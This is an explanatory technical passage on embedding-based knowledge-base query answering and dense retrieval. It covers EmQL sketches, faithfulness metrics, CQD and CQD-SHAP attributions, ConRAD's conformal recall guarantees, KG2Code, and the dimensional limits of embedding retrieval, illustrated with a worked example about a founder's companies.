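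The bound also needs care when the software combines sketches, because the theorem as stated covers a sketch made directly from a set. EmQL adds two sketches for "or" and multiplies them slot by slot for "and". Collisions can make the product larger than the sketch of the intersection, although Sun and colleagues state that the two are equal. If one set contains only Oslo and another only Tromsø, both sketches have a 1 in the same two slots, and so does their product. A lookup would then find Oslo in an intersection that is empty, though such errors should be rare with 20 rows.

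Each sketch in the main experiments had 20 rows of 2,000 slots, or 40,000 numbers. For a small KB such as FB15k-237, a test KB drawn from Freebase, an exact list of weights for every entity would have needed only 14,505 numbers and made no collision errors. Sketches save space with larger KBs, such as the one with 904,938 entities that Sun and colleagues used for one set of English questions.

### Measuring logical faithfulness

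Sun and colleagues call a system logically faithful to the extent that it behaves like ordinary logical inference on entailed answers, with its soft queries returning the entailed answers that a hard query would. To measure this, they trained each system on the full KB and asked queries that the stored triples fully answer, so a hard query would get everything right.

They reported Hits@3, the percentage of correct answers that rank in the top three. They used Ren and colleagues' method, which ranks each correct answer only against wrong ones, so if a question has fifty correct answers, the other forty-nine can't push one out of the top three. The table gives averages over nine kinds of query on FB15k-237. For the right-hand column, Sun and colleagues trained the systems on a KB with some triples removed and tested them on answers that needed those triples.

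| System | Entailed answers | Answers needing a missing triple |
|---|---|---|
| Query2Box | 36.2 | 26.8 |
| EmQL | 94.2 | 35.8 |
| EmQL without sketches | 57.4 | 35.5 |

These scores from 2020 are dated, but they showed that a soft query could fail badly on facts it had been given. Query2Box was only moderately better at returning stored answers than at guessing missing ones. Even on questions that needed a single stored triple, such as which companies Mira founded, it scored 58.5, while EmQL scored 100. Query2Box's score fell to 11.7 on queries that joined two conditions and then followed another relation.

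The sketches had almost no effect on guessing but a very large effect on entailed answers. Sun and colleagues suspected that models which generalise well don't have room for all the facts in a large KB. When they increased Query2Box's vectors from 400 numbers to 2,000, its score on entailed answers fell to 31.5. This test is inconclusive because 400 was a tuned setting and even 2,000 is far below the number of entities.

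*Logic Embeddings for Complex Query Answering* (Luus, Sen and colleagues, 2021) used the same test to compare more systems. On FB15k-237, GQE scored 31.6, a method that represents queries as probability distributions scored 51.8, and the paper's own method, which represents a set by values between true and false, scored 54.1. On the two other test KBs, the paper's method did better than the version of EmQL without sketches. EmQL's advantage in faithfulness therefore came largely from the sketches, at least in these comparisons.

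A high Hits@3 score means less than matching a hard query. If Oslo, the correct answer, came third behind two wrong cities, it would still count as a full success. A system could therefore score 100 even if every list it returned began with a wrong answer.

### Does the sketch show which answers are entailed?

Sun and colleagues proposed a partial remedy in the same Broader Impact section as their 2020 warning. They conjectured that one can often tell entailed answers from generalised ones, at least approximately, by checking whether an answer is in the sketch. They left validating this to future work.

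The check would be easy to add. A system could rank cities by the centroid alone, so that Bergen could appear, and then look up each city in the sketch. It would label cities found in the sketch, such as Oslo, as entailed, and the rest, such as Bergen, as generalisations.

The search can miss entailed answers. This is a bigger problem than collisions in the sketch, which are very rare with 20 rows. EmQL scored 88.8 on entailed answers to queries that joined three conditions, so some of those answers ranked too low even with the sketch in use. If an answer is absent from the sketch because the search failed to retrieve its triple, the check would misclassify a stored fact as a guess.

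The check also has only two outcomes, so it would put noise and useful predictions under the same label.

The most serious difficulty arises when the question is in English. Sun and colleagues built EmQL into systems that answer such questions and learn only from the correct answers. These systems calculate a relation's centroid from the words of the question. Because the correct relation is unknown, they give it an all-ones sketch, which returns 1 for every lookup. The factor in the scoring formula that should exclude wrong relations is therefore always 1.

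Suppose Mira's KB also contains t7: sells_in(Velo, Bergen). The centroid calculated from the word "based" is probably closest to based_in, but sells_in may be close too. In the second step, t7's subject fits because Velo is one of Mira's companies, and the all-ones sketch lets its relation through. Bergen therefore enters the answer's sketch with some weight. The check would label Bergen as entailed, and a stored chain does connect Mira to Bergen, but that chain shows where her companies sell things rather than where they are based.

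This could happen often, because the search returns a fixed number of triples however few are relevant. The systems retrieved 100 triples per step for questions about films and 1,000 for WebQuestionsSP, a set of general questions. If the KB has only a handful of triples about Mira's companies, the search could retrieve most of them, whatever their relations. The correct ones should have larger weights, but then the label depends on a cut-off, not on membership alone.

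A reviewer of *Faithful Embeddings for Knowledge Base Queries* asked whether all-ones sketches in the intermediate steps would be a problem when *k* is large. The reviewer noted that with these sketches "and" and "or" have identical representations, because EmQL uses the same average centroid for both. The reviewer also wanted a more basic experiment that would encode a set of similar entities, decode it, and compare the result with the original.

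The WebQuestionsSP system can also make the Stavanger mistake. It combines the results of following one relation with the results of following two, so one step from Mira through t6, based_in(Mira, Stavanger), could add her home city to the answer's sketch.

The systems still gave correct answers. On MetaQA3, a set of film questions that require three steps through a KB, EmQL's top answer was correct 99.1% of the time with sketches and 60.9% without. On WebQuestionsSP, the figures were 75.5% and 53.2%. The entity sketches clearly helped, even though the relations had none. Sun and colleagues explain that errors in entailed answers act as noise while the rest of the system is being trained.

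However, faithful lookup was not enough for high accuracy. An earlier system that represents sets exactly, and so makes no errors on entailed answers, reached only 72.3% on MetaQA3. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to combining learning with embeddings. The 99.1% score also does not directly measure which relations the system followed, since training and scoring both compare answers.

A developer could get a better record from EmQL by saving the triples each step retrieves, with their scores. For Oslo, the log would include t1 to t4. For Bergen, it would include t7, and a reader could see that t7 has the wrong relation, whereas the sketch keeps only the weight t7 contributed.

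### Later tests of the scores

Later researchers tested related properties instead of sketch membership. The most relevant is whether a system's ordinary scores rank entailed answers above predicted ones. Galkin, Zhu and colleagues (2022) argued in *Inductive Logical Query Answering in Knowledge Graphs* that a reliable system should first return everything that follows from the stored facts and then add other probable answers.

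They measured this with ROC AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen entailed answer scores higher than a randomly chosen predicted one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. On queries without negation, a system trained only to predict single links scored 0.692, and a version that also used information from neighbouring entities scored 0.776. GNN-QE, which learns from the pattern of relations between the query's starting points and each candidate, scored 0.973 on these queries and 0.885 on queries with negation.

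Even at 0.973, the ranking doesn't show where the entailed answers stop and the guesses begin, and that point differs from question to question. The predicted answers in this test were also all correct answers that needed a missing triple. The comparison left out wrong entities, so it doesn't show whether the scores would separate them from stored facts.

High faithfulness does not guarantee good separation. *A Foundation Model for Zero-shot Logical Query Reasoning* (Galkin, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes UltraQuery, a model trained on queries over one KB and run on others without retraining. It recovered entailed answers almost perfectly on graphs of every size tested, but it was slightly worse than GNN-QE at ranking them above predicted answers, because the two groups' scores overlapped. The researchers noted that this overlap did not directly harm the main results, since the standard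 measures remove entailed answers before ranking the rest. A developer who worked only to improve those measures would therefore have little reason to fix the overlap.

Multiplying scores can be enough to rank an answer that includes a guess above one based entirely on stored triples. UltraQuery gives each entity a value between 0 and 1 for each condition and multiplies the values where the query has an "and". Suppose one answer meets three conditions through stored triples, each with a value of 0.95. Its score is about 0.86. Another answer meets two conditions through stored triples at 0.98 each and the third through a guess at 0.92, so it scores about 0.88 and ranks higher.

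The problem disappears if stored triples always have a value of exactly 1. In *Rethinking Complex Queries on Knowledge Graphs with Neural Link Predictors*, Yin, Wang and Song (2023) proved that if every stored triple has the value 1 and every other triple has less, a method called FIT gives a score of 1 to every entailed answer to a query without negation. In their experiment, such answers came first for every kind of query without negation. They believed that only Sun and colleagues had considered faithfulness before them, although the papers from 2021 and 2022 had both tested it. This suggests that the idea had attracted little attention.

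The converse, that an answer scoring exactly 1 is entailed, matters more for labelling answers. It follows from the same assumption if the method scores an answer by its best route, because any route that uses a guessed triple includes a value below 1, which makes its product less than 1. A lower score would mean that the answer needs a guess. Yin and colleagues tested the ranking of entailed answers but did not use the value 1 as a label in that experiment. FIT also starts from a formal query, so if a parser had chosen sells_in instead of based_in, Bergen would score 1.

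The guarantee does not hold for queries with negation. A condition such as "has no office in Bergen" may be true in the KB because the matching triple is absent, but the model might still give that triple a value of 0.3. The negated condition then has a value of 0.7, so an answer that a hard query would return scores below 1. In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, the average ranking score for entailed answers was 100 without negation, but between 65.2 and 90.5 for the five kinds of query that included it.

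## Telling stored facts, inferences and noise apart in graph answers

A predicted answer can depend largely on stored facts. For Bergen, the model has to predict only where Tindra is based, because the KB already holds the other link (t5). A longer question might require the model to predict several links, each of which adds a chance of error.

### How much of an answer is a guess?

In *Is Complex Query Answering Really Complex?*, Gregucci, Xiong and colleagues (2025) counted how many triples must be guessed to reach each answer in two standard tests. One uses FB15k-237, and the other uses NELL995, a KB that software extracted from the web. Every answer in these tests needs at least one triple that was hidden during training. When several routes led to the same answer, they chose the one with the fewest hidden triples.

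One of the questions asks for actors who performed in a film shot in New York City and distributed on Blu-ray. Each answer depends on three links: from the city to a film, from Blu-ray to the same film, and from the film to an actor. The answer "Kirsten Dunst" requires predicting only one link, because the training data already has the other two for *Spider-Man 2*. The answer "Andy Serkis", who was in *King Kong*, requires predicting all three. Of the FB15k-237 answers to questions of this form, 96.7% require predicting one link and 0.1% require predicting all three.

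Other forms of question gave similar results. On FB15k-237, between 86.8% and 98.3% of the answers to multi-link questions needed just one predicted link, excluding plain "or" questions, which a single link can always answer. On NELL995 the range was wider, from 49.5% to 98.5%.

Systems did much worse on answers that needed more guesses. The table shows mean reciprocal ranks (MRR), multiplied by 100, for three-step chains on FB15k-237. An answer in first place scores 100, second place 50, and third place 33. Complex query decomposition (CQD) scores every link with a model trained to predict single links. QTO also looks up the stored links, and for these questions it is equivalent to FIT.

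| System | All test answers | One link missing | All three links missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNN-QE | 11.8 | 12.0 | 4.8 |
| CQD | 7.8 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| QTO | 15.6 | 15.8 | 5.0 |

The first two columns nearly match because answers with one missing link make up 97.2% of this test. A developer who saw only the overall score would not notice how badly a system did when it had to guess a whole chain. The last column covers only about one answer in a thousand, so its exact values are less certain. Gregucci and colleagues built new tests with equal numbers of easy and difficult answers. On questions that join three conditions, QTO's score fell from 54.6 to 10.1.

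They also changed CQD slightly, giving every link in the training data the highest possible score. This raised its overall score from 20.7 to 24.0 on questions like the one about actors, but on answers with all three links missing, the score fell slightly, from 7.6 to 7.5. The gain therefore came from using stored facts properly, with no improvement in guessing missing links.

This partly helps anyone who wants to label answers, because if a typical predicted answer contains one guess, a label can name it, for example "Bergen, if Tindra is based there". But the share of such answers depends on how the triples were hidden. Gregucci and colleagues hid them at random, whereas real gaps probably cluster, since a neglected company entry may lack a base, a founding date and a list of owners all at once. They also built a test from ICEWS18, a KB with dated links, by hiding the most recent links.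 The best score for predicting a single link was 16.6, compared with 46.7 on FB15k-237. The KBs differ in other ways too, but predicting later facts from earlier ones seems to be harder than filling randomly placed gaps.

The counts also describe the links an answer needs, which may not be the links the model used. A model could rank Dunst highly because she is in many films, without using the two stored links.

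### Does the model use the question?

Brunink and colleagues tested that possibility by comparing five neural methods with their path-counting method. For the question about Mira, this method would first replace her with "anyone". It would then count the paths to each city that lead from any founder through any company. If two cities tied, it would count how many things of any kind are based in each. If they still tied, it would count every link that points to each city.

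The first step discards all information about Mira, so this method would produce the same ranking of cities for every founder in the KB. Even if it ranked Bergen highly and Bergen was the right answer, the ranking would reflect only how common Bergen is. A neural method that cannot beat this ranking has not shown that it uses any information about Mira.

The comparison used the harder tests by Gregucci and colleagues, which cover three KBs and seven forms of question. The neural methods scored higher than path counting in 83 of the 105 comparisons, but in only six of the 15 on three-step chains. On FB15k-237, the best neural method scored 4.0 on these chains and path counting 3.9. The neural methods had a much clearer advantage on questions that join several conditions. With three conditions on ICEWS18, GNN-QE scored 26.5 and path counting 1.0.

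Brunink and colleagues also checked whether the methods ranked the same entities near the top. For questions with a single link, the lists from path counting and three of the neural methods overlapped fairly well on two of the KBs. The overlap was much smaller for more complex questions, which makes it unlikely that the neural methods were simply counting paths.

The researchers concluded that the two approaches capture complementary patterns, because taking the better of the two rankings for each question raised QTO's score on three-step chains from 3.8 to 5.6 on FB15k-237. This evidence is weaker than it looks. Choosing the better ranking requires knowing the correct answers, as Brunink and colleagues acknowledge, and it can't lower the score even if the rankings differ only by chance. Pairing QTO with a second training run of itself would provide a useful comparison, because separate runs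 of one model can also disagree a great deal.

### What changes when the model is retrained

Méroué, Gandon and Monnin (2026), in *Link Prediction or Perdition*, measured that disagreement. They trained seven kinds of embedding model on three KBs, five times each, and changed only the random seed. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting values of the embeddings and the order in which the model receives the triples. (One model was too large for their hardware on FB15k-237.)

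The overall scores barely changed with the seed. On FB15k-237, the RotatE model had an MRR of 0.288, with a standard deviation of 0.001 across the five runs. From those figures alone, a reader would conclude that the seed made no difference.

Individual answers changed a great deal between runs. For most pairings of model and KB, two runs gave different top answers to about 40% of the questions. Two RotatE runs on FB15k-237 shared an average of 4.3 of their top ten answers. For nearly a quarter of the questions, no entity appeared in the top ten of all five runs. All five runs returned the same ten entities for only 54 of 40,932 questions.

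Both results can be true because MRR depends only on where the known correct answer ranks. If that answer is fourth in every run, the three entities above it can all change without affecting the score. A user who reads from the top of the list may see only those three.

Suppose one run ranks Bergen first for Tindra's base, another ranks Trondheim first, and a third ranks Stavanger first. All three were trained on the same triples, so the differences must be due to chance. That is a good reason to treat Bergen as noise, or at least as a very weak prediction. However, an unstable answer can still be correct, because some questions have dozens of correct answers and two runs could rank different ones first.

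A stable answer can still be wrong, since every run may learn the same misleading pattern. TransE was the most stable model, and its runs shared nearly eight of their top ten answers. But on WN18RR, a KB of word meanings, its MRR was only 0.194, while another model reached 0.435. Méroué and colleagues found no clear link between accuracy and stability, except that badly trained models tended to be unstable.

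One practical use of these results would be to train several copies of a model and show how many return each answer. "Four of five runs returned Bergen" is easy to understand, although it measures agreement rather than truth. Méroué and colleagues tried something similar when they had groups of five runs vote on a ranking. Voting made every model more stable, but substantial disagreement remained, and training the extra copies costs more.

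Training with the same seed on five different graphics processors also caused about as much disagreement as changing the seed, so a record of the seed and model version may not be enough to reproduce an old answer without the trained model itself. The study tested only single missing links. In a chain of links, a changed prediction at one step can change what the system evaluates at the next, so the disagreement could well be worse.

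### Keeping the intermediate answers

Labelling an answer as a stored fact, an inference or noise requires more detail than its final score. EmQL adds all the routes to a city into one weight, but CQD keeps track of the best route. CQD scores each link separately, combines the scores along each route, often by multiplying them, and gives each answer the score of its best route. The table uses invented scores for Bergen.

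| Company | Mira founded it | It is based in Bergen | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norda | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.095 |
| Velo | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.095 |
| Tindra | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.54 |

Bergen's score of 0.54 comes from the route from Mira through Tindra to Bergen. A developer can check each link on that route against the KB. The first link is in the KB as t5, but the second is not. The system could then label Bergen "predicted" and identify based_in(Tindra, Bergen) as the guess.

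The route can also help expose noise. If Bergen's best route ran through Norda, a user could see that the model had guessed a second base for a company that the KB already places in Oslo. That guess might be correct, since companies can have several offices, but it would deserve more suspicion than a guess about Tindra. Without the route, the user would see the same city and score in both cases.

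CQD's scores alone would not safely identify stored answers because, as with UltraQuery, a route that includes a guess can outscore one made entirely of stored links. CQD also keeps only a limited number of candidates at each step (ten in the experiments described below), so it could drop the company that leads to the right city. It would be safer to run a hard query as well, label everything it returns as entailed, and use CQD's routes to explain the remaining answers.

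### Giving each step credit for the ranking

*CQD-SHAP* adds a measure of how much each step gained from guessing. It runs the query with every combination of looked-up and guessed steps and records how one chosen answer ranks each time. These are invented ranks for Bergen:

| founded | based_in | Bergen's rank |
|---|---|---|
| looked up | looked up | 500 |
| guessed | looked up | 500 |
| looked up | guessed | 2 |
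| guessed | guessed | 2 |

A step's credit is its Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the people who produced it. In this case the "people" are the steps of the query. The formula averages how many places the answer gains when one step switches from lookup to guessing, over every order in which the steps could switch. With two steps there are only two orders:

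```
credit(founded)  = ½ × [(500 − 500) + (2 − 2)]  = 0
credit(based_in) = ½ × [(500 − 2) + (500 − 2)]  = 498
```

The credits always add up to the total gain, which is 498 places here. They show that Bergen's position comes from the guess about where a company is based, so a user should check that step first.

The credits don't show which company led to Bergen. If the model had reached Bergen through Norda, because Bergen's embedding resembles Oslo's, the four ranks and both credits could be the same. The user would need CQD's route to tell these cases apart.

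*The Animatrix* shows why this matters. Exact lookup ranked the film 9,811th, while CQD ranks it 14th. The KB records its distributor, Warner Home Video, but not that the distributor belongs to Time Warner. The distribution step gets a credit of +9,963 and the subsidiary step gets −166, even though the missing fact is the subsidiary one.

CQD's top ten predictions for subsidiaries were all companies that the KB already listed, and Warner Home Video was not among them. According to *CQD-SHAP*, the film rose in the ranking because the model predicted that one of these related companies had distributed it. The answer is correct, but the inference that led to it is probably false. An editor who trusted this attribution would look for a missing distributor and overlook the real gap.

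Credits can also show where guessing did harm. Paul Weller is a correct answer to another query, for pianists who are also rock artists, but the KB lists him only under rock. He ranks 56th when the system looks up both steps and 61st when it guesses both. The piano step gets a credit of +123.5 and the rock step gets −128.5, which add up to the loss of five places. He rises to 33rd when the system guesses the piano link and looks up the rock link, so guessing the rock link, which the KB already had, made his ranking worse.

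CQD ranked Billy Joel first for the same query, and he is a correct answer, a well-known rock pianist whose best-known song is "Piano Man". *CQD-SHAP* presents him as a false answer because the test's list of correct answers wrongly omits him, and uses the credits to show that the piano step contributed most. Tests of this kind count any true fact missing from the full KB as an error, so some of the "noise" they measure is correct predictions.

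To test the credits, the researchers took the step with the most credit and looked it up instead of guessing. MRR fell by between 2.24 and 45.70 percentage points, depending on the KB and the form of question. In every case it fell further than when they chose the step by simpler methods, such as picking the link with the lowest score. However, the credits are averages of such changes in rank, so the result is weaker evidence than an independent test would give, and largely checks the formula against the quantities used to calculate it. It also doesn't show that the credits help people find mistakes.

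The calculation is fast, averaging 31 to 140 milliseconds per answer, because the queries have at most four steps. The published ranks leave out all the other correct answers, but in ordinary use nobody has a complete list of those, so the ranks and credits would be somewhat different.

### Looking up first and guessing where necessary

A system can limit its guesses to cases where stored facts are not enough, instead of explaining them afterwards. *ConRAD* (Horchidan, Zeiher and colleagues, 2026) does this by combining an ordinary graph database with UltraQuery, which it uses to predict one link at a time. The user chooses a target for recall, the share of all correct answers that the system returns. ConRAD then tries to meet that target while keeping precision, the share of returned answers that are correct, as high as possible.

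The main example is a query with 750 correct answers. Lookup alone found 13% of them and returned nothing false. Prediction without calibration found 92%, but its precision was only 58%, so it returned about 690 correct answers and about 500 wrong ones. With a recall target of 90%, ConRAD reached 94% precision. If it found exactly 90% of the correct answers, it returned 675 of them and about 43 wrong ones.

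ConRAD gives stored and guessed links separate ranges of scores. In the experiments, stored links scored from 0.5 to 1 and guesses scored below 0.5. A stored link's place in its range comes from a hash, which turns the triple into a fixed but arbitrary number. A guess gets about half of the model's own score. With invented values, the links in Mira's case would look like this:

| Link | In the KB? | Starting value | Final score |
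|---|---|---|---|
| based_in(Norda, Oslo) | yes | hash of 0.3 | 0.65 |
| based_in(Velo, Oslo) | yes | hash of 0.8 | 0.90 |
| based_in(Tindra, Bergen) | no | model score of 0.8 | 0.40 |

Each step has a threshold. At 0.35, all three links pass, and the system returns Oslo and Bergen. At 0.7, only Velo's link passes, so the system returns Oslo and doesn't run the prediction model. At 0.95, no link passes, so the system doesn't return Oslo even though it follows from the KB.

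The separate ranges would make an excellent label, because any link that scores at least 0.5 is a stored fact and any link below that is a guess. The ordinary scores in GNN-QE and UltraQuery have no such clean boundary. Horchidan and colleagues use the ranges to set thresholds, but a developer could also save each link's range and show the user which links on each route were guesses.

The example with a threshold of 0.95 shows that ConRAD can drop stored facts to keep its lists short, and that the choice of which facts to drop is arbitrary because it depends on the hash. A user who sees only looked-up answers may therefore wrongly assume that the list contains everything the KB supports. A system meant for auditing could avoid this by always keeping the stored links, but its lists would be longer.

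### What the recall guarantee covers

ConRAD chooses its thresholds with conformal risk control, a statistical method that limits an average error without assuming that the model's scores are accurate probabilities. The developers first run 2,000 queries with known answers. A single dial makes all the thresholds stricter or looser together, and for each setting they measure the average share of correct answers that the system missed. They then choose the strictest setting that satisfies

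```
n/(n + 1) × average share missed + 1/(n + 1) ≤ allowed share missed
```

where *n* is the number of calibration queries. The extra terms allow for the limited sample. With 2,000 queries and an allowance of 10%, the average share missed in calibration can be at most 9.955%.

The resulting guarantee applies to average recall over many queries, so finding every answer to nine queries and none to a tenth would still count as 90%. With 40% of the links hidden, ConRAD returned nothing for 29.2% of three-step queries on FB15k-237 at a recall target of 60%, and for 3.3% at a target of 90%.

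The guarantee also doesn't limit the number of wrong answers. Horchidan and colleagues replaced UltraQuery with a weaker version and recalibrated the system on NELL995. Recall was never more than 0.017 below the target. But on queries that join two conditions and then follow another link, the best precision fell from 0.90 to 0.66, so a third of the returned answers could be wrong while the guarantee still held. The guarantee also doesn't give the probability that Tindra is based in Bergen.

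Across all the experiments, measured recall fell at most 0.046 below its target. Horchidan and colleagues consider such gaps consistent with a limited calibration sample and the fixed grid of settings they searched. The guarantee assumes that future queries resemble the calibration queries. If users started asking about different relations, the developers would need to calibrate again with queries that have complete answers, which an incomplete KB cannot supply.

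ConRAD's calibration improved precision only slightly. Horchidan and colleagues compared ConRAD with a simpler system that combined lookup and prediction but used thresholds chosen by hand. They required at least 60% recall with 20% of links hidden. On three-step queries over FB15k-237, precision was 0.96 for ConRAD, 0.95 for the simpler system and 0.82 for prediction alone. The simpler system was more precise on two of the nine combinations of KB and query, by 0.01 and 0.02. Most of the gain over prediction alone therefore came from using stored facts where they existed. Calibration mainly let users set a recall target without searching for thresholds.

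Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Path Reasoning*, warn that such guarantees can fail when developers calibrate each step separately. Their example is the question "Where did the director of *Inception* study?" If the first step leaves out Christopher Nolan, the second cannot reach University College London, however generous its threshold is. Separate calibration also creates a statistical problem. The first threshold depends on all the calibration queries and determines which scores appear at the second step, so those scores are no longer comparable with a new query's scores in the way the proof requires.

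Lin and colleagues therefore score complete paths and treat each question as one unit. ConRAD also avoids the main problem, because it measures missed answers at the end of the query. But it uses the same 2,000 queries to put the steps' scores on a common scale and to choose the final setting. This is a milder version of the dependence that Lin and colleagues describe, and with so many queries, the effect is probably small.

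The two systems also offer different guarantees. The guarantee in *Conformal Path Reasoning* concerns the chance that the returned set contains at least one correct answer. The set for Mira's question meets this condition if it contains Oslo, whatever else it includes. This suits a person who will check every candidate, but it doesn't support Bergen in particular.

### Executed answers and fallback answers

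A system that reasons with a language model can separate answers by how it obtained them. *KG2Code* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns a small part of a knowledge base into Python code that builds a graph. A language model then writes a program to search this graph, with comments describing each step and its expected result. If the program runs, its output becomes the answer, which the researchers call a "hard" answer. If it fails, the system takes a "soft" answer from the last comment.

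For Mira's question, the program would loop over the graph's links to collect her companies and then their cities. The model might write the comment "cities: Oslo" beside the code. It writes this before the program runs, so the comment is only a prediction of what the program will find. A soft answer is therefore the model's own interpretation of the facts, even if the model was given those facts.

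Most answers came from programs that ran. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the language model, the rates of unanswered questions imply these proportions for two sets of questions about Wikidata:

| Question set | Executed answer | Fallback answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiWebQuestions | about 90% | about 9% | 1.5% |
| LC-QuAD 2.0 | about 82% | about 16% | 1.7% |

Wu and colleagues report how often the system returned exactly the right set of answers with and without the fallback. If unanswered questions count as wrong, these totals imply that about 67% of executed answers and 40% of fallback answers were exactly right on WikiWebQuestions, compared with about 79% and 61% on LC-QuAD 2.0. The label is therefore informative, although part of the difference may arise because programs fail more often on difficult questions.

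On questions where the program ran, the executed answers were substantially more accurate than the answers in the comments. When a question had several correct answers, the comments sometimes left out names, whereas a loop over the graph was more likely to collect them all.

Even so, about a third of the executed answers on WikiWebQuestions were not exactly right. A program can run without errors and still follow the wrong relation, as in the Stavanger example. The rule for a hard answer also requires only that the program runs, so if the model wrote "Bergen" into the code instead of searching for it, the output would still count as hard. Someone would have to read the program or trace where each value came from to notice.

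The program also has access to only part of the KB, at most about 100 triples in the experiments. If t4 were not among them, a program that counted Mira's companies in Oslo would return one instead of two. Wu and colleagues started from the triples that the correct query needed and added irrelevant ones. In ordinary use, the correct query isn't known, so a system would probably miss relevant facts more often.

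The comments could also help users spot errors. When Wu and colleagues prepared training examples, they kept only those in which the program's output and the comment were both correct. A live system cannot check correctness this way, but it could compare the two and warn the user when they differ. If the program returned "Stavanger" and the comment gave "Oslo", the user would have reason to inspect the query. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because one misreading of the question could produce both answers.

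"Hard" and "soft" would make poor labels for users because "hard" has nearly opposite meanings in different papers. A hard answer in *KG2Code* comes from running a program over stored facts, while in *CQD-SHAP* it is one that stored facts cannot produce. "Looked up" and "predicted" are clearer, but "looked up" would be accurate for a program's answer only if the program took every value from the graph.

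## How embedding search chooses passages, and whether the choice can be explained

Most written text has never been converted into triples, so many question-answering systems search the text itself. Dense retrieval does this by comparing the embedding of a question with the embeddings of passages. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020) showed that it could outperform keyword search. A developer can check a predicted triple against the knowledge base, but it is harder to explain why a system retrieved a passage, because the system scores the passage as a whole, not sentence by sentence.

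### From a question to a list of passages

A dense retriever works in these steps:

1. Before anyone asks a question, a neural network called an encoder converts every passage into an embedding, and the software stores the embeddings in an index.
2. When a question arrives, a second encoder converts it into an embedding of the same length.
3. The software scores passages by the inner product of the two embeddings, the calculation that EmQL uses to find triples.
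4. It returns the *k* passages with the highest scores. *Questions Are All You Need to Train a Dense Passage Retriever* (2022) gives 20 and 100 as examples of *k*.
5. In many systems, a slower model then reads the question together with each returned passage and puts the passages in a new order. This is called reranking.

A reranker can compare the question's wording with the passage's, which separate encoders cannot do. But it has to run once for every passage, so systems use it only on a short list, and it cannot recover a passage that step 4 left out.

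Scoring every passage is also slow in a large collection, so systems commonly use approximate nearest-neighbour search. One design groups similar embeddings in advance and searches only the groups closest to the question. This can skip a passage that would have scored well. An auditor who has the embeddings can check for skipped passages by running an exact search.

Suppose someone asks "Where is Tindra based?", the collection has three passages, and the question's embedding is (0.6, 0.8, 0). All the numbers in this example are invented.

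| Passage | Embedding | Inner product | Keyword score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tindra makes sensors for fish farms and moved to Bergen in 2021." | (0.48, 0.64, 0.6) | 0.80 | 3.5 |
| "The start-up has its headquarters in Stavanger." | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.96 | 0 |
| "The Tindra sensor is based on sonar." | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.36 | 5.6 |

The Stavanger passage is about another company and shares no words with the question, yet it has the highest inner product. If *k* is one, the system does not retrieve the passage about Bergen.

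The keyword scores imitate BM25, a standard formula that adds up a contribution from each word of the question. A word contributes more if it is rare in the collection or occurs several times in the passage, and less if the passage is long. BM25 also wrongly ranks the sonar passage first. But the passage's score of 5.6 splits into 4.0 for "Tindra", 1.5 for "based" and 0.1 for "is", so anyone can see that it matched the wrong sense of "based".

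An inner product can be split into contributions just as exactly. The Stavanger passage gets 0.48 from the first number and 0.48 from the second. But these numbers have no names. The retriever in *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (2026) uses 1,024 of them for each text, and a reader would learn nothing from a list of so many small contributions.

A system can therefore easily record which passages it retrieved by saving the list with its scores and the version of the index. Explaining why it retrieved those passages and not others is much harder. *What the Query Remembers* (2026), a study of search in classical Arabic poetry, measured how adding AI-written explanations to the poems affected search results. Changes in BM25's results tracked the query words that an explanation added. For all nine dense encoders on one of the collections, how much closer the explanation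 brought the poem to the query in embedding space predicted the changes better than shared words did, but that measure is close to the retrieval score itself.

### Passages that never reach the list

A saved list also has no entry for a relevant passage that the search missed. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved that embeddings of a given size cannot return every possible combination of passages if the relevant ones must beat the rest by a clear margin. For a collection of *n* passages:

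```
numbers per embedding ≥ log(number of possible sets of k passages) / log(1 + 1/γ)
```

Here γ is half the required gap between the lowest relevant score and the highest irrelevant one. The proof uses two facts: different sets of passages need question embeddings at least 2γ apart, and a sphere with a given number of dimensions can hold only a limited number of points that far apart. With a million passages and a gap of 0.2, being able to return any set of two passages requires embeddings with at least 12 dimensions. Sets of 100 require at least 425, and sets of 1,000 at least 3,296.

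They then built a dataset called LIMIT to test real retrievers. It contains 50,000 short descriptions of people and the things they like, and 1,000 questions such as "Who likes apples?" Each question has exactly two correct descriptions. The correct descriptions all come from a group of 46, and the questions cover nearly every possible pair in that group.

Retrievers with one embedding per text did poorly on these simple questions. *Retrieval Faces Hard Limits*, a summary of the work, reports that the best of them reached 19% recall within the first 100 results, and Google's Gemini Embeddings reached about 10%. BM25 reached nearly 90%. Even when the collection contained only the 46 relevant descriptions, no embedding model found every correct one in its first 20 results.

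Too few dimensions cannot be the whole reason the models did poorly. Weller and colleagues solved the 46-description version with embeddings of 12 numbers by adjusting the numbers directly to fit the answers. The models they tested had embeddings of between 1,024 and 4,096 numbers.

If no particular gap between scores is required, embeddings of five numbers are enough to return any two documents from a collection of any size. One way is to give document number *t* the embedding (1, *t*, *t*², *t*³, *t*⁴). A query that should return documents 2 and 5 then has the coefficients of −(*t* − 2)²(*t* − 5)² as its embedding. Its inner product with each document's embedding equals the value of that expression, which is zero for documents 2 and 5 and negative for all the others. In general, 2*k* + 1 numbers are enough to return any *k* documents. *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*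 (S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses this result to argue that dimension alone does not explain the failures on LIMIT.

Such an arrangement would be useless in practice because the scores can be almost equal. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, give a formula for the margin that 2*k* + 1 dimensions can guarantee. For pairs from 50,000 documents, this margin is roughly 10⁻²⁰, which would be lost to ordinary rounding. But they also proved that the number of dimensions needed for the best possible margin grows in proportion to *k* × log(*n*/*k*), so a collection can become far larger without needing much longer embeddings.

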